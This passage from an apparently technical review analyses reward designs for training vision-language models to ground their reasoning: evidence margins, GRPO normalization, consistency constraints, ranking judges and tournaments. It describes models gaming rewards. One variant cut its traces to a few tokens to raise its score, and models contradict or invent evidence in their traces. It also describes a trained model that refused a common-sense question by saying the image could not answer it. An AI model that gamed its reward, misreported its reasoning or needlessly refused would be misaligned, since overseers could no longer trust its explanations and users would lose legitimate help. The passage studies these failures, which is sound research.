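The function tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose hiding the other regions lowers the log-probability by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and hiding the evidence lowers it by 0.7. The margin is then about 0.67. But if the other drops are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, an evidence drop of only 0.52 gives a margin of about 0.98, provided $\epsilon$ is tiny. With just three regions for comparison, a negligible difference can look like strong dependence.

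The reward combines the margin with a score for correctness, $R_{\text{ans}}$:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\,g(m) + 0.10\,m, \qquad g(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.20}\right).$$

The factor $g$ is close to 1 when the margin is 0.67, exactly 0.5 when it is zero, and close to 0 when it is −0.67. A correct answer can therefore lose nearly all its credit, which raises the separate question of whether correct answers still score higher than wrong ones.

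In one example, two rollouts give the correct count of four wheels on a car. One bases its count on the usual layout of two at the front and two at the back, and scores 0.11. The other bases its count on the wheels that are visible, one at the front, two at the back and a spare, and scores 0.78.

The printed formula for $s(\Omega)$ can't produce this difference, because it includes the image, the question and the answer but not the trace. Working back from the two rewards gives an $R_{\text{ans}}$ of about 0.7 for both rollouts, so their margins must differ. The program presumably calculates the probability of the answer after each rollout's own trace. Even so, the default version scores only the final answer. It tests whether the answer needed a region of the image, but not whether the wheels described in the trace are real or whether describing them affected the count. It might even penalize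 a clear trace, since one that ends "so there are four wheels" can make the answer 4 almost certain whatever the image shows.

### How often the margin separates rollouts

On counting questions, 99.5% of groups had unequal rewards, and 90.0% contained rollouts with the same answer but different rewards. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a remote control, 79.0% of groups were still tied. The model often wrote the same short denial in several rollouts, which therefore received the same reward. The training set for the main experiments contained questions on counting, attributes and spatial relations, but no yes-or-no questions.

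Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The table with the 99.5% figure also lists zero reward variance for 24.0% of counting groups, when the share should be at most 0.5%. For the correctness-only reward, one test found unequal rewards in 5.1% of groups and another in 100%. The evidence margin can clearly separate some correct answers, but these figures don't establish how many more it separates than the correctness-only reward.

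The margin is also noisy for any single answer. Hiding the evidence region had more effect than hiding the other regions for 63.4% of counting questions and 55.0% of yes-or-no questions, where chance would give 50%. On average, though, the margin does respond to the right part of the image. It fell from 0.268 to 0.015 when the experimenters replaced the relevant box with one around a random object.

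### The gains and their baselines

In the main controlled comparison, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the same 15,314 questions for 2,000 steps, with and without the evidence margin. The nine benchmarks cover counting, spatial relations, visual illusions, mathematics and general knowledge. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Correctness only | Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.8 | 89.9 | 93.9 |
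| SpatialEval | 52.7 | 40.5 | 54.4 |
| HallusionBench | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| FREAK | 10.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| MathVista | 80.0 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| MMBench | 88.0 | 79.4 | 88.6 |
| MMMU | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| ScienceQA | 90.8 | 82.2 | 93.6 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

On average, *Evidence-RL* scored 12.58 points above correctness-only training and 11.34 above the untrained model. Three repeat runs gave nearly the same results, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the baselines are a bigger concern.

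Correctness-only training lowered the score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, by 30 points. Two rival methods, retrained on the same data, scored 37.3% and 33.2%. Something in the shared training setup evidently damaged the model or the form of its answers. The model trained with the evidence reward avoided this damage, either because of the reward or for another reason. A fairer test would compare it with a correctness-only run that keeps the model's original ability. Without MMMU, the average advantage over correctness-only training is 9.2 points, but correctness-only training also lowered scores on four other benchmarks.

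The untrained Qwen3.5-9B's score on VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple visual perception, looks like a mistake. The paper reports 46.44, the same score as for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Every trained version of Qwen3.5-9B scored between 69 and 73.4, including one that did badly almost everywhere else, so the untrained model's true score was probably much higher. Without this benchmark, the average gain over the untrained model is 9.4 points. The gains on three other models were smaller, at 1.3, 4.6 and 5.9 points.

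One variant applied the margin to the whole trace, which is closer to the idea of rewarding stated evidence. It earned a higher reward during training, but its traces on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the default version. When asked how many beds an image showed, it wrote "The beds/2", while the default model described the upper and lower bunks before answering. The reward was averaged over tokens, so the model could raise it by leaving out connecting words that didn't depend on the image. Average accuracy was only 0.7 points lower than with the default version, but the traces contained almost no explanation to check.

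Training a model to depend on an image can also discourage legitimate use of general knowledge. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank image. In one, the model must choose whether the mass of a cement truck is 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model chose correctly, but the Evidence-RL model replied that it couldn't tell from the image. That caution is useful when the answer must come from the image, but not when common sense is enough.

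### Can a reward that reads only text detect grounding?

*Evidence-RL* argues that a reward based on text alone can't distinguish an answer grounded in the image from a lucky or habitual one. Let $S$ be the reward, $I$ the image, $Q$ the question, $\hat{Y}$ the answer, and $G$ a variable that is 1 if the answer is grounded and 0 if it isn't. The argument is that

$$S \perp I \mid (\hat{Y}, Q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(S; G \mid \hat{Y}, Q) = 0.$$

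The left side means that, once the question and answer are fixed, the reward is independent of the image. The right side means that the reward then carries no information about grounding, where $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ is mutual information. A reward calculated only from the question and answer has this property, so two rollouts that both count four wheels receive the same reward, however they arrived at the number.

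Once the reward also depends on the trace, the left side can fail. Suppose half of the correct rollouts are grounded, and 80% of the grounded ones mention the car's unusual wheels, compared with 20% of the ungrounded ones. A judge given only the text can raise its estimate that the answer is grounded from 50% to 80% when it finds such a mention, because the trace carries information about the image.

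That information lasts only as long as grounded and ungrounded traces read differently. If the judge rewards mentions of unusual wheels, the model may learn to add them everywhere, and the estimate falls back to 50%. Text-only rewards are therefore fragile under training, but the proof doesn't show that they are useless from the start. The paper also concludes that the image-based margin reduces uncertainty about grounding, but this result explicitly assumes that the margin carries information about grounding, which the experiments have to support.

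### Consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, prove how much consistency can show about faithfulness. Their driving model takes a camera image $o$, writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a maneuver $z_3$, then produces a path $a$. They call the model mechanistically faithful if each stage affects the path only through the stages after it, so the image can influence the path only through the text. If someone changes the maneuver from "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, even if the image originally led it to stay in its lane.

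Testing this during training would require constant interventions, so they check consistency instead. For five pairs of stages, such as the image and the scene description, or the justification and the path, $R(u,v)$ is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The whole trace is consistent only if every pair is:

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v).$$

If the model is mechanistically faithful and the consistency judgments are perfect, $\mathcal{F}$ always equals 1. In such a model, each stage comes only from the one before it, so anything in a later stage must trace back to an earlier one. An inconsistent trace therefore shows that the reasoning was unfaithful. But unfaithful reasoning can also produce a consistent trace, because a network can calculate the path directly from the image and also write a trace that matches it. In the rollout about the famous company, for example,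 every step is consistent even though the answer came from memory.

The proof also assumes that when one stage produces the next, the two agree in meaning, but neither dependence nor consistency guarantees the other. For example, a model could learn to turn right whenever it writes "keep lane". Overwriting the maneuver would then reliably change the path, even though the model's words and actions would contradict each other.

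The driving experiments also treat the two properties separately. Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs and used its scores as a reward. On driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of responses were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% after training on path accuracy alone, but the average path error was about 4% larger. Two other rewards aimed more directly at dependence. One favored traces that helped predict the path, and only 25.0% of responses were consistent after training with it. The other substituted stored alternatives for parts of the reasoning and reached 43.9%, about the same as training on path accuracy alone.

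One test of whether more consistent models also responded better to new evidence used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model recognized the hazard and changed its path in response in five scenes (7.6%), while the model trained on path accuracy did so in three (4.5%). These counts are too small to establish that the more consistent explanations had any greater influence on the driving.

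## How can an evidence score break ties without outweighing correctness?

After choosing a check, a trainer must still combine its score with the outcome reward. The simplest way is to add a small multiple of the score, so that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and perfect evidence adds, for example, 0.1. This small weight doesn't always limit the score's influence, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, the rescaling cancels the weight.

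### Why a small bonus isn't small in a tied group

Suppose four rollouts are all correct and have evidence scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Each earns $1 + w e_i$, where $e_i$ is its score and $w$ is a positive weight. If the scores have mean $\bar{e}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the rewards have mean $1 + w\bar{e}$ and standard deviation $w\sigma_e$. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(1 + w e_i) - (1 + w\bar{e})}{w\,\sigma_e} = \frac{e_i - \bar{e}}{\sigma_e}.$$

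The weight $w$ cancels, so it doesn't affect the advantages. Here $\bar{e}$ is 0.55 and $\sigma_e$ is about 0.287, which gives advantages of +1.22, +0.17, +0.17 and −1.57 whether $w$ is 1 or 0.001. The rollout with the poorest evidence gets a more negative advantage than a wrong answer gets in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers (−1).

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, prove the same result with the constant $\epsilon$ that many programs add to the denominator. The denominator above becomes $\sigma_e + \epsilon/w$. They set $\epsilon$ to one millionth, so in this example the advantages would halve only if the weight fell to about 3.5 millionths.

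The weight $w$ doesn't cancel in a mixed group. If four wrong rollouts with a reward of 0 join the four correct ones and $w$ is 0.1, the correct rollouts with the best and worst evidence get advantages of +1.07 and +0.91. The same 0.08 difference in reward produces an advantage difference of 0.15 in the mixed group and 2.79 in the tied one.

GRPO amplifies a judge's errors in the same way. Suppose four traces are equally good, and the judge's scores of 0.609, 0.606, 0.606 and 0.601 differ only by chance. These scores are a hundred times closer to their mean than those in the example above, yet the advantages are again +1.22, +0.17, +0.17 and −1.57. As a model learns to give uniformly good evidence, judging errors therefore account for a growing share of what it learns from tied groups. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a more general result in which, other things being equal, the minimum error in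 GRPO's estimate of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but a judge that scores longer traces slightly higher will steadily push the model towards longer traces.

Gwak and Ritter trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without reference answers, treating the most common answer among eight rollouts as correct. Rollouts with that answer earned +1, adjusted by at most 0.05, and all others earned −1. In one run, the adjustment came from a score based on how the model's uncertainty varied over the response. This score doesn't check evidence, but it enters the reward in the same way an evidence score would. Another run used random scores, which shows how much effect a bonus can have when it contains no information.

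On three benchmarks outside the training problems, this score beat random numbers by 1.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.5. On CriticBench, where the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct, training with the score and training with random numbers both reached 68.0%, compared with 66.8% for training without any adjustment and 67.8% before training, so the gain over unadjusted training on that test isn't evidence that the score helps. Gwak and Ritter describe a stricter control that shuffles the real bonuses among the agreeing rollouts of each group, so the rewards keep the same spread but lose their connection to the traces. An experiment on evidence scores needs a control of this kind, because a comparison with ordinary GRPO can't separate the value of the evidence from the effect of reactivating tied groups.

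### Making the weight matter again

Dr. GRPO keeps a small bonus small because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.1, the four advantages become +0.035, +0.005, +0.005 and −0.045, compared with ±0.5 for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. But in ordinary groups that mix right and wrong answers, omitting the division also reduces the influence of questions that the model seldom solves. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

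A floor on the standard deviation, such as the 0.1 used in ViBES, avoids that problem. In a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so the floor affects only groups whose rewards are nearly tied, not those with both right and wrong answers.

*GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the resulting advantages, and rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. A trainer can multiply the evidence advantage by a weight before adding it, so the normalization within the group doesn't cancel the weight. The table compares these treatments for a weight of 0.1, before any rescaling across the batch. It shows the highest and lowest advantages for the four rollouts with real differences in evidence and for the four that differ only by chance.

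| Treatment | Real differences | Chance differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +1.22 and −1.57 | +1.22 and −1.57 |
| No division | +0.035 and −0.045 | +0.00035 and −0.00045 |
| Division by at least 0.1 | +0.35 and −0.45 | +0.0035 and −0.0045 |
| Separate normalization | +0.12 and −0.16 | +0.12 and −0.16 |

Separate normalization limits the total influence of the evidence score, but it still treats chance differences like real ones. The floor seems better for a noisy judge.

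### Five ways to put the score into the reward

Write $r$ for the outcome reward of 1 or 0. Five designs cover most of what trainers do:

- **Bonus for correct answers only:** $r(1 + we)$. GRPO-CARE's bonus for likely answers is of this type.
- **Bonus for all answers:** $r + we$. Yu and colleagues added their sufficiency score in this way.
- **Multiplying gate:** $r\,e$, so a correct answer without support earns nothing.
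- **Centered bonus:** $r(1 + w(e - \bar{e}_+))$, where $\bar{e}_+$ is the average score of the correct rollouts in the group. Gwak and Ritter use this form and also cap the difference.
- **Bonus in tied groups only:** $1 + we$ if every rollout in the group is correct, and plain $r$ otherwise.

When every answer is correct, all five rewards give the same advantages under ordinary GRPO, because each is then a constant plus a positive multiple of $e$. The choice of reward matters when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. The table shows the advantages for a group with two correct and two wrong answers, at a weight of 1. In each pair, one answer has good evidence (0.9) and the other has poor evidence (0.1).

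| Design | Correct, good evidence | Correct, poor evidence | Wrong, good evidence | Wrong, poor evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | +1.43 | +0.44 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| All answers | +1.41 | +0.16 | −0.16 | −1.41 |
| Multiplying gate | +1.72 | −0.40 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Centered | +1.57 | +0.17 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Tied groups only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The gate makes the poorly supported correct answer less likely, almost as if it were wrong. Giving the bonus to all answers barely reduces the likelihood of the well-supported wrong one. Centering keeps the average reward for a correct answer at 1, so a lenient judge can't raise the rewards of all correct answers at once.

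Giving a bonus only to correct answers can also give a correct answer a negative advantage if the bonus weight is too high. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct with an evidence score of 1, one is correct with a score of 0, and one is wrong. At a weight of 1, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the average is 1.625, so the correct answer with a score of 0 gets a below-average reward. Its advantage is positive only if the weight is below 1/6. In a group of $G$ rollouts with both correct and wrong answers, any weight below $1/(G-2)$ keeps the advantage of every correct answer positive.

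Scoring only tied groups removes that danger and saves judge calls, but it treats the same trace inconsistently. For example, a group might have seven correct rollouts, one of which invents a quotation from the annual report, and an eighth that gives the wrong year. The rollout with the invented quotation then gets an advantage of +0.38, the same as the six with honest quotations. If the eighth rollout were also correct and well supported, the group would be tied, and the evidence scores would give the rollout with the invented quotation −2.65. Adding 0.1 times the evidence score to the reward of every correct answer is more consistent. When the eighth rollout is wrong, this gives the honest rollouts +0.42 and the one with the invented quotation +0.14, assuming evidence scores of 1 and 0 respectively.

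When every answer in a group is wrong, four of the designs leave the answers tied. Giving the bonus to all answers breaks the tie and, after GRPO's division, pushes the model at full strength towards the wrong answer with the best evidence. This could teach the model to quote the report accurately before it can interpret the income table, but it could equally teach the model to defend wrong answers more persuasively.

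### Does every correct answer outrank every wrong one?

To test whether correctness outweighs the evidence score in a design, a trainer can compare the lowest reward a correct answer can earn with the highest a wrong answer can earn. A bonus given only to correct answers passes at any positive weight, because correct answers earn at least 1 and wrong ones earn 0. A centered bonus passes at weights up to 1. Under the plain gate, an unsupported correct answer can earn as little as a wrong one, but never less.

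If wrong answers can also earn the evidence bonus, a correct answer always outscores a wrong one only when the bonus's weight is below 1. At exactly 1, a wrong answer with a perfect evidence score earns as much as a correct answer with a score of 0. Yu and colleagues used that weight for sufficiency, so a wrong answer with a self-contained trace could tie with a correct answer whose trace left something out. The two bonuses in VERITAS, the search method of Xu and colleagues, add up to only 0.07, well below that limit.

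*Evidence-RL* fails the test because its reward, $R_{\text{ans}}\,g(m) + 0.10\,m$, multiplies the answer reward by a gate on the evidence margin $m$ and then adds a margin-based bonus for all answers. A correct answer with $R_{\text{ans}} = 1$ and a margin of −1 earns about −0.10, because the gate $g$ is almost zero, while a wrong answer with $R_{\text{ans}} = 0$ and a margin of +1 earns +0.10. The wrong answer scores higher whenever its margin is close to 1 and the correct answer's is below about −0.2. Since the margin is noisy, this could happen fairly often.

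The paper says that correctness remains the dominant influence, on the assumption that $R_{\text{ans}}$ approaches zero for a wrong answer. But a note to its list of settings defines $R_{\text{ans}}$ as 30% answer score and 70% response score, both computed from log-probabilities. This definition doesn't guarantee a value of exactly 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. For example, a wrong answer with an $R_{\text{ans}}$ of 0.2 and a margin of 1 would earn 0.30, more than the 0.26 for a correct answer with an $R_{\text{ans}}$ of 0.7 and a margin of −0.05.

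The gate adds little to tie-breaking. In the test where 94.9% of groups tied on correctness alone, the gate and a plain bonus based on the margin each cut that share to 3.5%. The gate did better on a measure of shortcut bias in yes-or-no questions, with a gap of 0.015 compared with 0.075 for the bonus. Within an all-correct group, the severity of the gate hardly matters. If half the group earned 0.78 and half earned 0.11, like the two wheel counts described earlier, GRPO would give them +1 and −1, just as it would if they had earned 1.01 and 1.

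### Faithful GRPO: minimum standards in place of a bonus

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, set minimum levels for the quality of the reasoning and let the training program adjust the weights. They first showed that training a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial-relations questions with an ordinary outcome reward raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, but also raised the share of answers that contradicted their own traces from 7.4% to 26.1%.

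Their method maximizes the usual reward for correctness and format subject to three constraints. A judge given only the text must find that at least 95% of correct answers follow from their traces. A judge given the image must find that, on average, 95% of the sentences about the image in the traces of correct answers are accurate. For questions with annotated regions, the boxes the model draws around its evidence must average at least 0.7 in overlap score.

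The first two averages include only correct answers. Otherwise the model could meet the constraints with wrong answers that were coherent and well grounded.

Each constraint $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$, called a Lagrange multiplier, which starts at 1. After each batch of questions, the program compares the average score $\bar{c}_k$ with the required level $\tau_k$ and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k),\; 0,\; 5\big).$$

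The clip function keeps the weight on consistency between 0 and 5. If 75% of the correct answers in a batch are consistent, the weight rises by 0.01. If all of them are, it falls by only 0.0025, so it would take 400 such batches to lower the weight from 1 to 0. Training therefore continues to reward consistency long after the model has met the standard.

Following GDPO, the program normalizes every signal separately within the group and then adds them up:

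$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C A_C + \lambda_S A_S + \lambda_G A_G,$$

where $C$, $S$ and $G$ stand for consistency, accurate sentences and accurate boxes. When all the rollouts for a question are correct and well formatted, $A_{\text{task}}$ is zero and the other three terms can still separate them. Kancheti and colleagues also argue that separate normalization rescues a score that is the same for every rollout in a group. It can't, because subtracting the mean gives zero in either case. What it does is stop a reward with a wide spread from drowning out one with a narrow spread.

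Faithful GRPO doesn't guarantee that correct answers outrank wrong ones. Suppose four of five rollouts are correct, but one of those four has an answer that contradicts its reasoning trace. The task advantages are +0.5 for each correct rollout and −2 for the wrong one. The contradictory rollout's consistency advantage, normalized over the four correct rollouts, is −1.73. If the wrong rollout gets no consistency term, the contradictory one ranks below it once $\lambda_C$ exceeds about 1.44, and $\lambda_C$ can go as high as 5.

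In practice, accuracy rose. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and boxes added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and boxes as multiplying gates | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate normalization, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Separate normalization, fixed weights of 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
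| Full method with adjustable weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement in consistency does not depend on multipliers. A plain additive reward removed more than four-fifths of the contradictions but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and separate normalization with fixed weights removed nearly all the rest. Adjusting the weights raised accuracy by 0.9 points, a gain small enough that repeat runs are needed to confirm it. More than half of the full method's average gain over ordinary training came from one benchmark, MindCube, where the ordinarily trained model contradicted itself in 57.1% of its responses.

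The gates' poor result fits the table of advantages above, in which a gate pushes down correct answers with poor support. But this effect doesn't explain why so many contradictions survived, and Zhao and colleagues had more success with a similar gate on unaltered questions.

The share of accurate sentences about the image rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, still well below the 95% required in training, although the test used new questions and a different judge. The constraints evidently push the model toward the required level but don't guarantee that it gets there. A comparison with GPT-5 confirmed the marking by the program that checks whether answers are right, but it didn't cover the judges of consistency and grounding, on which the main results depend.

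### ReVeR: secondary scores only between equals

A reward can rank responses by correctness first and use the evidence score only to order those that are equally correct, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a lexicographic rule of this kind in ReVeR, a system that scores responses to open-ended instructions. One model reads the instruction and writes a list of criteria, some of them hard rules, such as a word limit, and others principles, such as vivid language. A second model judges each response, running a short program when a rule requires counting.

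Every hard rule scores 0 or 1 and every principle scores from 0 to 100. If a response satisfies $h$ hard rules and averages $\bar{p}$ on the principles, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}.$$

The second term can't exceed 100/101, so no score on the principles can make up for a broken rule. A response that satisfies three rules and averages 10 on the principles gets 3.10, while one that satisfies two rules and averages 100 gets 2.99.

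On benchmarks where one of two responses is known to be better, 41% to 42% of pairs tied on the hard rules. Among those pairs, the better response scored higher on the principles 58% to 59% of the time. This signal is better than chance but weak, and GRPO would amplify it. In a group of just those two responses, the higher-scoring one would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1, even though that order would be right only about three times in five.

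Liu and Wang also used the score directly as a GRPO reward for a seven-billion-parameter model. The model's average across several instruction-following and chat tests rose from 53.9 to between 56.6 and 57.4, depending on which version of ReVeR supplied the criteria. They didn't train a model on hard rules alone, so we don't know how much the tie-breaking term contributed.

In another of their experiments, they trained the model that writes the criteria with a reward of 1 if the resulting scores favored the better response, and 0 if they tied or favored the worse one. The model began to write fewer hard rules and more principles. On chat prompts from RubricBench, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of pairs. But the system picked the better response no more often (52.3%, compared with 52.7% before), and its criteria matched the experts' less closely.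 A falling share of ties is therefore a poor measure of whether a tie-breaker works.

To use this rule for evidence, a trainer would have to give correctness a level of its own. ReVeR counts all hard rules equally, so if "the answer is correct" and "the quotation is in the report" were both hard rules, a wrong answer with a real quotation would tie with a correct answer and an invented one. Counting correctness double solves this:

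$$R = 2r + q + \tfrac{100}{101}\,e,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the quotation is in the report and 0 if it isn't, and $e$ is a graded score from 0 to 1. Every correct answer then earns at least 2 and every wrong one at most 1.99. When all eight rollouts give the right year and quote real sentences, only $e$ still varies, and ordinary GRPO would blow up even chance differences in it to full size. The lexicographic reward therefore needs a floor under the standard deviation as well.

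## Does ranking equally correct answers by their reasoning improve a model?

A judge that scores traces one at a time must apply the same standard to every trace. It may also give nearly all of them the same score, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such scores don't help rank the traces within a group. Comparing several correct rollouts side by side is easier, because the judge only has to decide which is better supported.

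Even a good ranking won't necessarily raise accuracy. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, state the condition for robots, where they break ties between equally successful movements by how hard the robot bumped into other objects. Write $g_s$ for the direction in which the parameters should move to increase success, and $g_q$ for the direction that increases quality. If

$$\langle g_s, g_q \rangle \ge 0,$$

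the two directions don't conflict, and a small step along $g_s + \lambda g_q$ improves both success and quality. In a tied group only the quality term remains, so the robot becomes more successful only if whatever improves quality also tends to raise its success rate over all the starting scenes of the same task. The condition seems to have held well enough on four simulated tasks, where the robots reached target success rates with up to 56% fewer trials. For written reasoning, it depends on what the judge prefers.

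### From tiers to rewards

*Prioritizing the Best* introduces a method called Groupwise Ranking Reward. A program first sets aside the wrong rollouts. A judge with 20 billion parameters then reads all the correct ones together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. Each rollout gets one point for every correct rollout in a lower tier and half a point for every other one in its own tier. With $n$ correct rollouts, $b$ of them ranked below and $c$ tied, the ranking reward is

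$$r_{\text{rank}} = \frac{b + c/2}{n-1} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Each pair of rollouts splits exactly one point, so the first term always averages one half. Subtracting one half centers the scores on zero.

Suppose the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. A beats the other three and scores 1. B and C each beat D and tie with each other, so each gets 1.5 points out of 3, or 0.5. D scores 0. After centering, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The program adds these to the outcome reward of 1, so the totals are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while a wrong rollout gets 0. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages when these four rollouts make up the whole group, and when the group also includes four wrong ones.

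| Rollout | Four correct | Four correct, four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.41 | +1.79 |
| B and C | 0 | +0.89 |
| D | −1.41 | 0 |
| Each wrong rollout | (none) | −0.89 |

Every correct rollout outranks every wrong one, but training can still make D less likely. Centering keeps the group's average reward equal to its share of correct answers, and a rollout ranked alone in last place among the correct ones earns 0.5. Its reward is therefore below average, and its advantage negative, whenever more than half the group is correct.

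If the judge puts every correct rollout in the same tier, all the ranking rewards are zero and an all-correct group stays tied. This helps because separate scores rarely match exactly, and GRPO would magnify their chance differences. However, a ranking doesn't show how much better one rollout is than another. With two rollouts, a slight preference produces rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, the same as when one is a full derivation and the other is a guess.

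### Better accuracy, and far fewer contradictions

The experiments used the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, with eight rollouts per question. Four training runs used the same data but different rewards. One used the outcome reward alone, and the other three each added a different score for the trace. The first score came from a process reward model, which is trained to grade individual reasoning steps and could see the image. The other two came from the 20-billion-parameter judge, which scored each rollout separately in one run and ranked the correct rollouts in the other.

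The main measure is reliability-conditioned accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly with a trace that also passes a judge's consistency check. The test used 500 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
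| Plus process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Plus separate judging | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Plus ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Ranking beat the outcome reward by 7.3 points on the main measure. Fewer contradictions account for 5.0 of those points and higher accuracy for the other 2.3. Separate judging removed nearly as many contradictions, so ranking's advantage over it is mostly 2.1 points of accuracy. With 2,500 test questions and no repeat runs, a gap of that size could be due to chance. More than half of the difference between ranking and separate judging on the main measure came from one benchmark, WeMath.

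The 510 open-ended questions show most clearly that reasoning can improve while accuracy stays the same. The model trained only on outcomes and the model trained with ranking both answered 44.7% of them correctly, but the outcome-only model gave a correct answer with a contradictory trace on 3.1% of the questions, compared with 0.4% for the ranking model.

Part of ranking's lead comes from the outcome-only run's decline later in training. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of all its responses with inconsistent reasoning rose from 6% to 19%. Its reliability-conditioned accuracy had peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, and stopping the run there would have cut ranking's lead from 7.3 points to 3.5. The rise in inconsistency may also vary between runs. In a separate comparison of training data, a run on the same image questions ended with 8.2% of responses inconsistent. Training on text-only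 school arithmetic lowered the figure from 5.0% to 3.4% without a judge.

The exact formula for turning ranks into rewards mattered little. Four versions gave reliability-conditioned accuracies between 53.2% and 54.7%, although the lowest was less than one percentage point above separate judging.

### Judges that can't see the picture

Neither version of the judge had access to the images. The prompt for separate scoring states this and tells the judge not to count a reference to the image as an error if it is plausible and nothing in the text contradicts it. The ranking prompt has no such instruction. It describes every question as a geometry problem and supplies the reference answer. Under either prompt, the judge can't check whether an observation is real, so a rollout that invents a label on a diagram can do well if the rest of its argument follows.

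Comparing the two judging runs can't show how much of the gain comes from reading rollouts side by side, because the runs also differ in other ways. Only the ranking judge receives the reference answer. Ranking rewards go only to correct answers, but separate scores also go to wrong ones, at a weight of 1, so a wrong answer can tie with a correct one. A cleaner test would give both judges the same information and center the separate scores among the correct rollouts.

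The evidence that ranking is more stable has a similar weakness. The experimenters took 500 questions with eight rollouts each and repeated the judging four times. The average variance of a rollout's reward was 0.026 with separate scoring and 0.016 with ranking, a reduction of nearly 38%. But ranking always gives a reward of zero to wrong rollouts and to a rollout that is the only correct one for its question, so some of the reduction may be automatic. The variance alone also doesn't show how large the random variation is compared with the real differences between traces, which is what matters for GRPO.

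Reliability-conditioned accuracy depends on a judge too. Manual inspection, which produced no error rate, found that the judge sometimes flags a sound response when the text of the answer options appears only in the image, or when the model changes its conclusion late in the trace. The measure also checks only whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, so an invented observation counts as reliable if it leads to the given answer.

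### A tournament for tied groups

Groupwise Ranking Reward acts on all groups with at least two correct rollouts, so its results don't show how much the tied groups contribute. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Reasoning Arena*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Ministral model on mathematics and science problems. Groups with both right and wrong answers kept their ordinary rewards. When all eight rollouts in a group had the same outcome, a judge compared their reasoning in pairs.

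The cheaper version of their tournament works as follows:

1. As each rollout finishes, the judge compares it with up to three that finished earlier: the current best, the median and the worst. This takes at most 18 comparisons for eight rollouts, while comparing every pair would take 28.
2. The judge chooses one of the two or declares a tie. The program randomizes the order in which it presents them, because language models often favor one position.
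3. The program estimates a strength $\beta_i$ for each rollout with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

4. It rescales the strengths so that the weakest rollout gets a reward of 0 and the strongest a reward of 1, then computes advantages in the usual way.

The third step is necessary because rollouts face different opponents, so comparing their raw win rates would be unfair. The fourth step stretches even small differences to the full score range. In one published example, two solutions both find nine functions by the same multiplication, and the judge prefers the one with an explicit statement that no other points may belong to the domain. If that were the largest difference in a group, the two solutions would still receive scores of 1 and 0.

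The table gives average scores over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, along with the average number of judge calls per group and rollouts generated per update.

| Training | Score | Judge calls | Rollouts generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.3 | 0 | 908 |
| Separate scores for every group | 47.3 | 8 | 712 |
| Tournament for every group | 51.6 | 28 | 465 |
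| Separate scores for tied groups | 51.3 | 3.8 | 660 |
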